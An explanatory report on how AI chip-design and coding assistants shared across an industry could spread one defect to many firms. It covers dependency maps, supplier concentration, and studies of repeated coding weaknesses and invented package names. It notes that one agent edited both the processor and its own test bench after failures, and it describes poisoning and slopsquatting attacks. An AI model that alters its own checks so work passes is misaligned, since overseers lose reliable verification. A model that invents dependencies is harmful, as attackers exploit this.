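# Common-mode failures when an industry relies on the same AI design assistant

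## What a common-mode failure is and where AI enters engineering design

A common-mode failure happens when several products, machines or firms fail in the same way because of one shared cause. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where the classic worry is a backup that fails together with the system it backs up. Firms that make chips, control software and other critical systems increasingly use AI design assistants, which propose, write, change or check engineering designs. Many of these assistants run on a few foundation models, which are large general models used in many separate AI products. A flaw in one of these models, or in a tool around it, could put the same defect into the products of competing firms at once. Chip design is the best-documented case.

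### Common-mode failure and its neighbours

The safety glossary of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more parts of a plant due to a single event or cause. A common mode failure is the narrower case in which the parts also fail in the same manner. If a flood stops a pump and shorts out a control panel, the two failures have a common cause. If one wrong setting makes three identical pumps shut down whenever the pressure passes a certain value, the failure is common-mode. The possible causes listed in the glossary include design deficiencies, manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural events.

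Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, repeats the nuclear definition almost word for word. The definition of common cause failures from the IEC, the standards body for electrical technology, adds that the items "would otherwise be considered independent of one another". Ten competing chip firms, each with its own engineers and customers, fit that description. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reported that the field had no standard definition of such failures, even though they had occurred in virtually every complex system that relies on redundancy.

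Independent failures have separate causes, so one gives an engineer no information about the next. In a cascade, one failure causes another. When a line in a power grid trips, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, which reproduces ISO wording for the drilling industry, excludes cascades by requiring that the failures not be "consequences of each other". An engineer can tell a cascade from a common-mode failure by considering what would happen without the first failure. The rest of the grid would stay up if the first line had not tripped, whereas firm B's chip would have the same fault even if firm A had never sold its faulty chip. Barriers between firms can therefore stop a cascade, but they do nothing against a defect that each firm already has.

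A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops a whole system because nothing can replace it. A design assistant can be one if a firm's engineers cannot work when the service goes down. A common-mode failure can happen even while the service is running normally, if the assistant gives every customer the same wrong answer.

### Ten firms with a 1% chance each

Suppose ten firms each design a chip, and each design has a 1% chance of a serious defect. The expected number of defective designs is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. This is true whether the causes are separate or shared, because expected numbers add up even when the events are linked.

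The chance that all ten designs are defective depends on whether the defects share a cause. If the causes are independent, the chance is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10^20. If a single flaw in a shared tool accounts for each design's entire 1% chance of a defect, then either all ten designs are defective or none are, and the chance that all ten are defective is 1 in 100.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
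|---|---|---|
| Expected number of defective designs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that no design is defective | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one is defective | 9.1% | 0 |
| Chance that all ten are defective | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that firm B's design is defective if firm A's is | 1% | 100% |

The second row shows that a round of ten chips is slightly more likely to have no defects when the firms share a cause than when they do not. A clean record is therefore no evidence that the firms' designs are independent.

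Real industries fall between the two columns, but even a small proportion of shared defects can account for most of the risk that every design is defective. If a tenth of each firm's 1% comes from a shared flaw, the chance that all ten designs are defective is still about 1 in 1,000. Sharing a tool may still be worthwhile. An assistant that halves every firm's defect rate to 0.5% lowers the expected number of defective designs to 0.05, but if all the remaining defects are shared, there is a 1 in 200 chance that all ten designs are defective. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse ten simultaneous defects are than ten scattered ones.

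### Concentration and correlation

Insurers have a direct stake in that last question because they spread their risk on the assumption that customers' losses are largely independent. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which distinguishes two ways AI failures could reach many firms. Concentration risk arises when firms depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems make similar errors because they have similar training data, architecture or decision logic, without a common supplier or an outage. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, published by Business Quarter the next day, concluded that a firm cannot judge its exposure by counting its software providers.

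Chip designers can face both risks. Ten firms that use one vendor's assistant have a concentration risk. Even with ten different assistants, they have a correlation risk if the underlying models learned circuit design from the same public code and picked up the same mistakes.

The distinction is useful, but it rests on expert opinion. The researchers held 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. According to Business Quarter, the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The joint team also sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that this scheme is purely conceptual and gives no failure probabilities.

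Even so, the zones help classify a shared design defect. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the second zone as risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once, and the fourth as systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone can determine in advance. A defect that an assistant has spread through an industry would plausibly belong in the fourth zone until someone traced it, and in the second afterwards. That tracing may start late. Netzwoche reports that correlated errors may show up only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies.

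### One chip project from specification to manufacture

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a circuit into a layout and checks the result. Some of these programs have used AI for about two decades. In 2026, design agents, which are assistants that run tools and take many steps by themselves, began to carry out whole projects. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours. *ChipOmni* (November 2026) describes an agent that took a larger chip through the same stages without human help after the start.

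A chip project begins with a specification, which states what the chip must do and its required speed, size and power. The specification for the *Design Conductor* processor was only 219 words long, which left many decisions to the agent. If an agent fills the same gaps in the same way for every customer, they all get the same design choices, good or bad. People can keep more control at this stage. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution (running instructions in whatever order saves time), approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design.

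Engineers next describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, stating how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock, and synthesis software converts the description into logic gates. When specialists met in December 2024 for the workshop summarised in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), writing this code from plain language was still one of the more ambitious uses of AI. Agents now do it routinely in published projects, but they had few examples to learn from. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Limits Of AI’s Role In EDA Tools*, Rob Knoth of the EDA vendor Cadence says that the public Verilog available for training is a fraction of the public code in C, a common programming language. Companies keep much of the remaining Verilog private.

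The thin supply also makes these demonstrations harder to interpret. Both *Design Conductor* and *ChipOmni* built processors for RISC-V, an open instruction set with many public designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges an objection from within the industry that such designs may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier. The newer version then designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. The objection also matters for common-mode failure, because if several models learned from the same few public processors, their design habits probably overlap.

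Verification, the check that the code meets its specification, takes place before any layout exists. Engineers write a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated chip and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Agents now write test benches too. The first *Design Conductor* checked its processor against Spike, an existing simulator of the RISC-V instruction set that the agent had not written. When the *ChipOmni* agent met repeated mismatches at the chip's general-purpose input and output pins, it changed the start-up program, the test bench, the processor's pipeline and the interface around it. Because one agent edited both the circuit and its test, a misreading of the specification could have entered both, and the simulation would then have passed.

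Some projects divide these jobs between models. In one configuration of the October study with the human supervisor, OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated design and review, while a Qwen model from Alibaba did implementation and analysis. The worker agents ran 115 simulations and 40 implementations for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and made 4 runs on a physical board. A board run is a stronger check than a simulation because real hardware does not depend on the agent's idea of how the circuit behaves, but it still tests only the cases somebody chose to run.

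Layout software turns the gates into geometry by placing each cell, a small ready-made block of logic, and routing the wires between cells. Chen and colleagues list several uses of AI in layout, including reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, for placing large blocks, and fast approximate models that predict timing and power without a full calculation. Commercial vendors adopted such optimisers well before language models could operate design tools. An agent also does the engineer's work of running the tools in order, reading their reports and trying again. The *ChipOmni* layout holds 224,181 working cells on 5.42 square millimetres. The *Design Conductor* processor runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Both are small beside the commercial chips with billions of transistors that Chen and colleagues have in mind, so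 the published cases show that an agent can complete every stage at modest scale.

Signoff is the final set of checks before manufacture. Design-rule checking confirms that the shapes obey the factory's limits, layout-versus-schematic comparison confirms that the layout matches the circuit, and timing analysis confirms that signals arrive in time. The *ChipOmni* design passed all three, and established non-AI programs such as Magic, KLayout and Netgen did the physical checks. AI has its smallest role at this stage. Most EDA tools remain rule-based, Semiconductor Engineering reports, and Knoth explains that signoff rests on trust that tools earn over generations. But language models have begun to write the design-rule code itself, according to Chen and colleagues, and a mistake in that code would affect every design it checks. Signoff can show that the layout matches the circuit and that the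 factory can make it, but a circuit that does the wrong thing can still pass.

The design then goes to the manufacturer, a step that engineers call tape-out. Manufacturers often recommend a reference flow, a sequence of tools and settings they have tested, so firms that use different assistants may still follow the same flow before tape-out. In the factory, AI models predict how patterns will print on the silicon and where weak spots will lower the yield. Once the silicon exists, nobody can edit the circuit. Software on the chip can sometimes work around a fault, but otherwise the firm must pay for a new version.

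### The parallel in safety-related software

Safety-related software follows a similar path. Engineers write requirements, write and test the code, obtain approval and install the program in a braking system, an infusion pump or a plant's control room. Before approval, an assistant can draft the requirements, write the code and produce the tests. Chen and colleagues also describe language models that generate inputs for fuzz testing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs to find failures. As with chips, the same model may write both the program and its tests.

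Nuclear engineers worried about common-cause failures in software long before AI assistants existed. The IAEA took up preventing such failures in digital control systems after its working group on plant instrumentation proposed the subject in 2003 and again in 2005. A protection system typically has several channels that measure the same quantity, so that one broken channel does not prevent a shutdown. If all the channels run the same program, a wrong threshold in that program makes all of them fail. The redundancy still protects against a broken sensor or a failed power supply.

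The two kinds of design also overlap. The IAEA's glossary has an entry for FPGAs because control systems in nuclear plants use them. The control system's designer, rather than the chip's maker, defines what these circuits do. An assistant that writes Verilog for consumer electronics could also write it for a nuclear plant's shutdown logic.

### Why a design defect differs from an outage

The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers illustrate shared dependence with the global IT outage of 2024, which did not involve AI. A faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage was severe, but people noticed it at once and knew which machines it had hit because those machines had stopped.

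A design defect can stay hidden for years because it may cause trouble only under a rare combination of inputs, at a certain temperature, or when an attacker looks for it. The IAEA counts a component as failed once it can no longer do its job, whether or not anyone needs it to. A fault in a backup, for example, may show only when the backup is needed. By that standard, ten chips with the same serious defect can all have failed on the day they leave the factory, even though they seem to work. The first visible breakdowns may then come years apart, in different industries, and look unrelated.

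Meanwhile, the firms keep selling chips with the defect. A supplier can end an outage by restoring the service, but correcting the assistant does not fix the chips it has already helped design. If the defect takes three years to surface, three years of chips from every affected firm will contain it, and those chips will be in cars, routers and medical devices whose makers may not know which assistant their chip supplier used.

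## Listing what the firms share

A carmaker that finds a faulty chip in 2029 will want to know which other chips could have the same fault. It can find out only if the chip designers kept a record of the tools and models behind each design. This record, called a dependency map, is a table with one row for each layer of the design process and one column for each firm. Two firms share a layer if the same supplier, product and version appear in both columns. The map also needs dates, because a flaw may exist in one version of a tool but not the next.

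Chip design needs six rows. The table below fills them in for firms that were designing advanced chips in late 2026.

| Layer | What it contributes | Main suppliers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Interprets instructions, writes code and chooses the next step | Nvidia's Nemotron models, available with agents from three EDA vendors; OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini as alternatives in one Cadence agent |
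| Vendor's agent | Splits a job into tasks, runs the tools and reads their reports | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |
| EDA engines | Simulate, lay out and check the circuit with conventional algorithms | The same three vendors, with Nvidia's mathematical libraries inside some engines |
| Design kit and reference flow | Describe a manufacturing process and a tested way to design for it | TSMC, for its own customers |
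| Licensed circuit blocks | Provide ready-made parts, such as memory interfaces | Cadence and Synopsys, among others |
| Cloud host | Runs the agents and engines | Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or the firm's own computers |

### The agents and the models under them

Burke (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that the three leading EDA vendors all presented long-running agents built on Nvidia's software at the industry's main design conference in July. Burke works for Futurum, an advisory firm that has had clients among the companies it covers, but the suppliers' own announcements support this account. NVIDIA (2026) lists Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens as users of its Nemotron models, which customers can run on their own machines and train further on their own designs. According to Burke, all three vendors also adopted OpenShell, an Nvidia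 program that isolates an agent and controls which tools and data it can reach.

The vendors disclose unevenly which model runs in which product.

| Product | Job | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys verification agent (AgentEngineer) | Plans tests, runs them and traces failures | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Synopsys workflows on Microsoft Discovery | Find the causes of failed tests; tune the layout | Not stated |
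| Cadence ChipStack | Writes and verifies circuit code | Nemotron, GPT or Gemini |
| Cadence AuraStack | Designs circuit boards and chip packaging | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Siemens Fuse EDA AI Agent | Coordinates tools and agents from first concept to signoff | Nemotron models |
| Siemens and TSMC rule-fixing agent | Repairs violations of the factory's layout rules | Not stated |

Synopsys calls the technology behind its agents AgentEngineer. In the verification product that Synopsys (2026) showed in July, a coordinating agent reads the specification and the design, sets test goals and passes work to specialised agents until the tests have exercised enough of the circuit. Customers were still evaluating the product at the time. An earlier workflow, which Synopsys (2026) presented in March, writes the circuit code from a plain-language specification, writes the test benches and runs the verification.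 A misreading of the specification could therefore enter both the circuit and its tests in a commercial product, as it could in the *ChipOmni* research project.

Synopsys's products also show how little an outsider can learn about the model layer. The chip company AMD is evaluating two Synopsys workflows that run on Discovery, Microsoft's platform for research and engineering agents. Synopsys (2026) named the cloud, the platform and the layout tool in its announcement, but no foundation model. Autopilot, a newer platform due for general release by the end of 2026, has seven specialised agents that work alongside customers' own models (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Two Autopilot customers could therefore have the same entry in the agent row and different entries in the model row.

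Cadence has been more open. It sells four agents: ChipStack for circuit code and verification, InnoStack for digital layout and signoff, ViraStack for analogue design, and AuraStack for boards and packaging. Cadence's *The Autonomous Chip-to-System Engineer Has Arrived* (2026) says that Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nvidia's processors and libraries power all four. But ChipStack customers can choose their model. Cadence also lists cloud-hosted models such as OpenAI's GPT, and in April it announced a version of ChipStack optimised for Gemini on Google Cloud.

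Marketing descriptions can obscure which model a tool uses. When ChipStack came out in February, Tom's Hardware's *Cadence embeds AI 'super agent' to assist engineers when designing EDA tools* repeated the company's description of it as a system trained for chip design rather than a general-purpose language model. An engineer who read only that might have left the model row blank or written "Cadence" in it. The entry also goes out of date quickly. The Gemini version came two months after the launch, and support for Nemotron 3 Ultra came two months after that.

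Cerebrus, an older Cadence product, is a different kind of AI that searches the settings of layout tools for combinations that make a chip faster, smaller or less power-hungry. Cadence counts more than 1,000 tape-outs that used its optimisation and assistant products, including Cerebrus. The new agents can't have been used nearly as much, so a map that lists only language models would leave out the AI with the longest record in finished chips.

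Siemens's agents repeatedly compare their decisions with the results of conventional physics-based engines, which Burke considers the most credible answer so far to engineers' scepticism about autonomous tools. In September Siemens and TSMC announced an agent that repairs design-rule violations. Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026) identifies Calibre, Aprisa and Solido as the Siemens programs behind it. Calibre checks design rules, so a firm that also uses it for signoff relies on the same software to find the violations and to confirm the repairs, whichever model proposes the changes.

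### The engines and their market shares

The new agents all depend on conventional EDA engines to simulate and check their work (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). That is reassuring as long as the engines do not share a fault of their own.

Firms that use different simulators may still depend on the same Nvidia code. Simulating heat or electric fields requires solving very large systems of equations, and vendors increasingly use Nvidia's libraries for this because they run quickly on Nvidia's processors. Cadence, Synopsys and Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment and simulation software, all use the same Nvidia library, cuDSS, in some of their products. An engineer who checks one vendor's simulator against another's may be running the same solver twice. Solvers are easier to test than language models, since a computer can put the answer back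 into the equations and measure the error. This dependency is therefore probably less dangerous than a shared model, but it still belongs on the list.

Market shares are harder to establish than the names. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls Cadence and Synopsys the two biggest EDA suppliers but gives no percentages, and neither vendor gave any in its July announcements. Shares of total revenue would be only a rough guide, because a chip firm may lay out its circuit with a Synopsys tool, check it against the design rules with Siemens's Calibre and simulate it with a Cadence program. An industry map therefore needs separate shares for each task, based on designs rather than sales. Manufacturers are probably best placed to collect these figures, because every design passes through them.

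### How a manufacturer certifies tools and flows

TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, gives its customers a process design kit for each manufacturing process. The kit contains the rules for that process, such as how close two wires may be, and models that predict how its transistors behave. TSMC's reference flows build on this kit.

EDA vendors in TSMC's programme get early access to technical details of a process and adapt their tools to it. Engineers then typically run each tool on test circuits and compare the results with a trusted reference, which for a timing tool may be a slow, detailed simulation or measurements on real silicon. They can test a rule checker on shapes with known violations to see whether it finds them all. If the results are close enough to the reference, the manufacturer certifies the tool for that process.

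TSMC publishes the outcome as grids, with a column each for Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens and a row for each kind of tool. In April 2026 the grid for A14, its upcoming 1.4-nanometre process, had 13 rows, including layout, timing, power and rule checking. TSMC also offered reference flows for its A16 process, for stacking several chips in one package and for moving analogue circuits from an older process to a newer one. Its EDA alliance had thirteen members, but the grids for its most advanced processes covered only these three.

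Certification improves quality because the manufacturer knows its process better than any customer does. If TSMC and a vendor find that a timing tool is wrong by 8% on a certain kind of wire, they can correct it once for every customer. Without the programme, each firm would have to find the error itself, and some would find it only in finished silicon. Aveek Sarkar, who runs TSMC's partner programme, said in Design & Reuse's *Inside TSMC’s Evolving Design Ecosystem* that it aims to simplify design, speed up schedules and reduce risk on the way to a successful tape-out.

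The same procedure makes firms more alike, since competing tools have to agree with one reference before TSMC approves them. If a transistor model in the kit overstates speed by 5%, three certified timing tools will all overstate it by about 5%. A firm that buys a second tool to check the first will see the two agree and may take that as confirmation. Customers can depart from the recommended flow, but they then have to do more of the testing themselves, so few have much reason to. The firms' calculations are therefore less different than the vendors' brand names suggest.

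### A design kit written for agents

In late November 2026, TSMC previewed an AI Design Kit that could make different firms' layout work more alike. Engineers can spend weeks writing the scripts that control how a layout tool places and wires a circuit. Guyot (2026), in *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite*, reports that TSMC has demonstrated how customers could leave that job to an agent.

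*TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes a kit that adds process information, layout guidelines and design methods to TSMC's existing design kit, in a form that agents can use directly. In the demonstration, an agent such as Cadence's InnoStack or Synopsys's Implementation Agent received a plain-language request, a language model and the kit, and produced a layout flow for A14. For larger jobs, TSMC proposes a coordinating agent at the customer's site that directs agents specialising in timing, power wiring or rule violations. The kit covers only the physical layout, and TSMC intends to keep it exclusive to its own processes.

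Customers have a strong reason to accept the help. A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's N5 family of processes. TSMC hopes to cut a typical chip project from about 18 months to 12 or less, though Faisal notes that this is a projection and that TSMC has given no commercial release date.

On the dependency map, the AI Design Kit would appear as written guidance shared by agents from competing vendors. A firm that switched from Cadence's agent to Synopsys's would change the agent row but keep the same instructions. A wrong guideline in the kit could therefore affect designs made with either agent.

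The scripts might vary more than before. A conventional reference flow is a fixed script that the manufacturer can test before customers receive it, whereas an agent may write a different one for each request. The drawback is that TSMC's certificate for a layout engine does not by itself cover the settings an agent chooses. Faisal calls the resulting flow qualified but does not explain who checks the new script written for each customer.

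### Circuit blocks and cloud hosts

Most chip firms combine their own circuits with finished blocks that they license for common jobs, such as exchanging data with memory. *Cadence, TSMC Work Together to Advance Design of AI Silicon* (Digital Engineering 24/7, 2026) lists Cadence blocks for TSMC's N2P process that support several kinds of memory and PCIe 6.0, a standard connection between components in a computer. *Synopsys, TSMC partner to accelerate AI systems innovation* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Synopsys also offers interface blocks and basic building blocks for TSMC processes.

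Licensed blocks are the oldest form of sharing on the map and the most literal, because competing products contain copies of the same circuit. Cadence and Synopsys each sell agents, engines and blocks, so one supplier may appear in three rows of a customer's column. Suppliers may also have designed their blocks with AI agents, so a chip firm that bans design assistants can still receive AI-written circuits, and it may find no mention of this in its licence.

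The cloud host matters mainly for outages, but it can also affect which model a firm uses. For example, a firm that picks Google Cloud gets the version of ChipStack that Cadence optimised for Gemini. Synopsys's Discovery workflows run on Azure. Firms that worry about secrecy can run open models such as Nemotron on their own computers.

### How a firm fills in its own column

The firm already has much of the information. Purchase records and licence servers show which engines it uses, and the engines normally write their version numbers into each run's log. Design kits have version numbers, and contracts list the licensed blocks. The engineer needs to collect these entries for each project at tape-out and store them with the design files.

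The firm has to ask its vendor about the agent and the model. It needs to know the exact model version, the dates that version was in use, any further training the vendor gave it and whether the vendor can change the model without notice. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can answer most of these questions itself, whereas a cloud service can replace a model overnight. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes and to keep the old version available until a project ends.

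The map should also record which steps the agent performed. A chip whose engineers used an assistant to summarise test reports depends on the model far less than one whose agent wrote the circuit and its tests, even if the map lists the same model for both. The firm should ask its suppliers of circuit blocks the same questions and add their answers to its map. Some will refuse for reasons of secrecy, and the firm should then record "unknown" rather than guess, because two unknowns may turn out to be the same model.

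No single firm can map the whole industry this way, because competitors rarely show one another their tool lists. The comparison has to come from someone who can see several firms' lists, such as a manufacturer, an insurer or a regulator.

### Counting suppliers by their weight

A plain count of suppliers can mislead when one of them serves most of the industry. The effective number of suppliers allows for this by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares:

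N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on. If four suppliers have 25% each, the squares add up to 0.25 and N is 4. If one of the four has almost everything, N is close to 1. The sum of squares is the chance that two designs picked at random come from the same supplier. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is.

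Suppose four vendors of design agents have shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10%. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.1225, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.315, so the effective number of vendors is 1 / 0.315, or about 3.2. If the first three vendors run on one foundation model and the fourth runs on another, the model shares are 90% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.82, and the effective number of models is about 1.2. Two designs picked at random have a 31.5% chance of sharing a vendor and an 82% chance of sharing a foundation model.

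The chip industry's real figure at the model layer depends on choices that customers have not made public. If Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens each had a third of the designs and every customer used Nemotron, the figure would be 1. If Cadence's customers split evenly between Nemotron, GPT and Gemini, Nemotron would have seven ninths of the designs and the other two models one ninth each, and the figure would be about 1.6. So a free choice of model at one vendor adds fairly little variety while the other two vendors stay with the same model supplier. For firms that design for TSMC's A14 process, the figure at the design-kit layer is exactly 1.

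The calculation needs a separate result for each layer. An average would hide the problem, because having many agents to choose from doesn't protect against a mistake in the one design kit they all use. Repeating the calculation for a particular group of products can also help. A vendor with 5% of all chip designs might have 60% of those for car brakes, and a car safety regulator would care about the 60%.

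The effective number is best read as an upper limit on variety, because the formula treats different suppliers as completely separate even though models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

### A shorter map for safety-related software

The layers of safety-related software have rough counterparts in chip design.

| Chip design | Safety-related software | Examples |
|---|---|---|
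| Foundation model | Foundation model | OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models |
| Vendor's agent | Coding assistant | Codex, Claude Code |
| EDA engines | Compilers and programs that scan code for errors | GCC, LLVM |
| Design kit and reference flow | The processor maker's development kit and the industry's coding rules | MISRA C, a set of rules first written for cars |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Operating systems and code libraries | FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices |

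The top two rows are more closely tied than in chip design. Codex normally runs on models from its maker, OpenAI, and Claude Code on models from its maker, Anthropic. A firm that knows which assistant it uses therefore usually knows its model supplier too, but changing the assistant changes both rows.

The two maps also overlap. In June, Cadence (2026) announced that ChipStack works with Codex and Claude Code, so one company could use the same assistant on a chip and on the software that runs on it. NVIDIA (2026) lists Dassault Systèmes, which makes software for designing aircraft, cars and other machines, among the first users of its blueprints for engineering agents. The three EDA vendors are also on the list. A car's body, brake chip and brake software could therefore be designed with different tools that share an Nvidia component.

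An analyst can't calculate an effective number from this map because it doesn't show what proportion of new braking, medical or plant-control software each assistant helped to write in 2026. Counts of programmers who use an assistant are a poor substitute, because a programmer may use one freely for an internal website but be forbidden to use it on braking code. The best evidence would come from the makers of these safety-critical systems, or from the bodies that approve them, if they asked which assistant and model version produced each submitted program and its tests.

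## Tracing how one fault reaches many designs

A dependency map lists the places where a shared fault could start. To judge the risk, an engineer also has to work out how the fault would reach finished products, because a firm may be able to stop it at any step on the way. Five routes seem most likely.

| Route | Where it starts | How it reaches the firms | What can end up in their products |
|---|---|---|---|
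| Learned habits | The model's training data | Engineers ask for similar things and accept similar answers | The same weakness in separately made designs |
| Predictable mistakes | An error that models repeat | An outsider learns the pattern and prepares for it | The outsider's code, or a weakness the outsider knows to look for |
| Updates | A new version of a model or tool | Customers receive it automatically | Changed output in every design made with that version |
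| Tampering | Training data or a shared component | Customers use the altered model or install the altered component | A planted flaw, or the effects of stolen passwords |
| Sudden loss | A legal order or a supplier's decision | The tool stops working for everyone at once | Hurried work, or designs finished with the same substitute |

Researchers have directly measured learned habits and predictable mistakes. The evidence on updates, tampering and sudden loss comes mostly from incidents in AI services and ordinary software, so it is less clear how far it applies to chips.

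### Habits learned in training

A language model learns to program by predicting existing code, and it picks up common mistakes along with common solutions. Suppose engineers at two firms ask the same assistant for a login page. If the model usually writes login pages one way, both firms get similar code with the same weakness. Neither engineer sees the other's code, so neither notices the resemblance. If both firms' tests miss the weakness, both products ship with it.

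Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how regular such habits are by having six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write 1,050 programs. Most were web applications of five kinds, such as online shops, blogs and internal company tools. The researchers scanned the code for weaknesses with two programs, CodeQL and Semgrep, and linked each finding to one of 59 things a visitor can do on a website, such as logging in or uploading a file. From these links they built a table for each model that predicts hidden weaknesses from visible features. In the table for Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, saving a new record is associated with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the database.

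The researchers then used the tables to predict weaknesses in new applications. They counted a success if the scanner found at least one of them. With CodeQL, the tables succeeded for 69% of the applications, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 73% and 20%.

The tables did almost as well on a kind of application that the researchers had left out when building them. The CodeQL success rate fell from 84% to 81% for GPT-5.2 and from 85% to 79% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The weaknesses therefore seem to come largely from how the model writes code, whatever the application is for. A firm that makes infusion pumps could share weaknesses with firms that use the same assistant to make games.

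However, designs made with the same model do not always share a flaw. The researchers also reworded each task four times and scored how consistently the same weaknesses came back. Scores ranged from 12% for xAI's Grok to 36% for Composer, from the makers of the code editor Cursor. The tables also raised many false alarms. The scanners found 54% of the weaknesses predicted for Gemini 3 Pro, the best result, and 36% of those predicted for GPT-5.2, the next best. The scanners make mistakes too. In a manual check of a sample, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns.

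Another test is relevant to firms that use different models. The researchers applied the wrong model's table to each application and measured what share of Semgrep's findings it predicted. That share was 16.4 percentage points lower on average than with the right table. The right table did 1.36 times as well, so a wrong one still predicted about three quarters as much. Some habits are specific to one model, but many seem to be common to all six.

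In a smaller study, different assistants also produced many of the same kinds of weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three office scripts: one to collect product prices from websites, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. Each assistant wrote each script once, for nine in total. Claude Code reviewed them and reported 45 weaknesses, which it reduced to 17 classes by removing duplicates. Nine classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

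These numbers probably overstate the overlap. The reviewer reported 45 weaknesses in nine scripts, exactly the maximum of five per script that its prompt allowed, so the totals could hardly differ between assistants. A single AI reviewer may also look for the same few problems in every script, and no person confirmed the findings. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT and Copilot may not count as separate suppliers.

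Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the kind of task, not the choice of model. The test with the wrong tables supports a weaker conclusion, that both matter. Firms that use the same assistant share all of its tendencies, while firms that use different assistants share only the tendencies common to most models.

Neither study included chips or safety-related software, so it is not yet known how strong such habits are there, but a fault would spread in the same way. Suppose many public designs contain a buffer that loses a word of data if one circuit fills the last free space on the same clock tick that another circuit reads from it. A model that learned from those designs might write the same buffer for ten firms. The synthesis and layout tools would reproduce the fault accurately because they translate the code they are given. Each firm's tests would catch it only if they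 happened to include a read and a write with exactly that timing. The small supply of public Verilog probably makes this more likely, because a model sees fewer correct examples to offset a mistake in one popular design.

### Mistakes that outsiders can predict

Most programs use ready-made packages, which programmers install from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package there. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and trying to install one usually fails. But if an attacker has published a malicious package under the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

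The trick depends on models repeating the package names they invent, and they do. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions in the answers referred to packages that did not exist. Together the models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented.

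Those 104 shared names are less than 5% of the list, but they account for 42% of the times the five models mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363, from Churilov's counts). The share of names therefore understates how much the models' errors overlap. A programmer who runs into an invented package is quite likely to have met one that the other four models invent too.

Churilov suggests two explanations. Public tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and AI companies all collect much the same tutorials. Models may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. In either case, if one company trained its model not to make the error, its competitors' models would still make it.

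The rate for the best models has hardly changed in two years. Churilov reused the questions from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which found an average rate of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, now does as well as the commercial models, at 4.8%.

Smaller models that programmers run on their own computers may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of such models, an automatic classifier flagged 179 of 823 recommended packages as invented, again 21.7%. Only about half of the 179 were missing from PyPI. The rest existed but had suspicious descriptions, and most of them resembled better-known packages. The classifier probably flagged some legitimate packages, since one of the names belongs to a project of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

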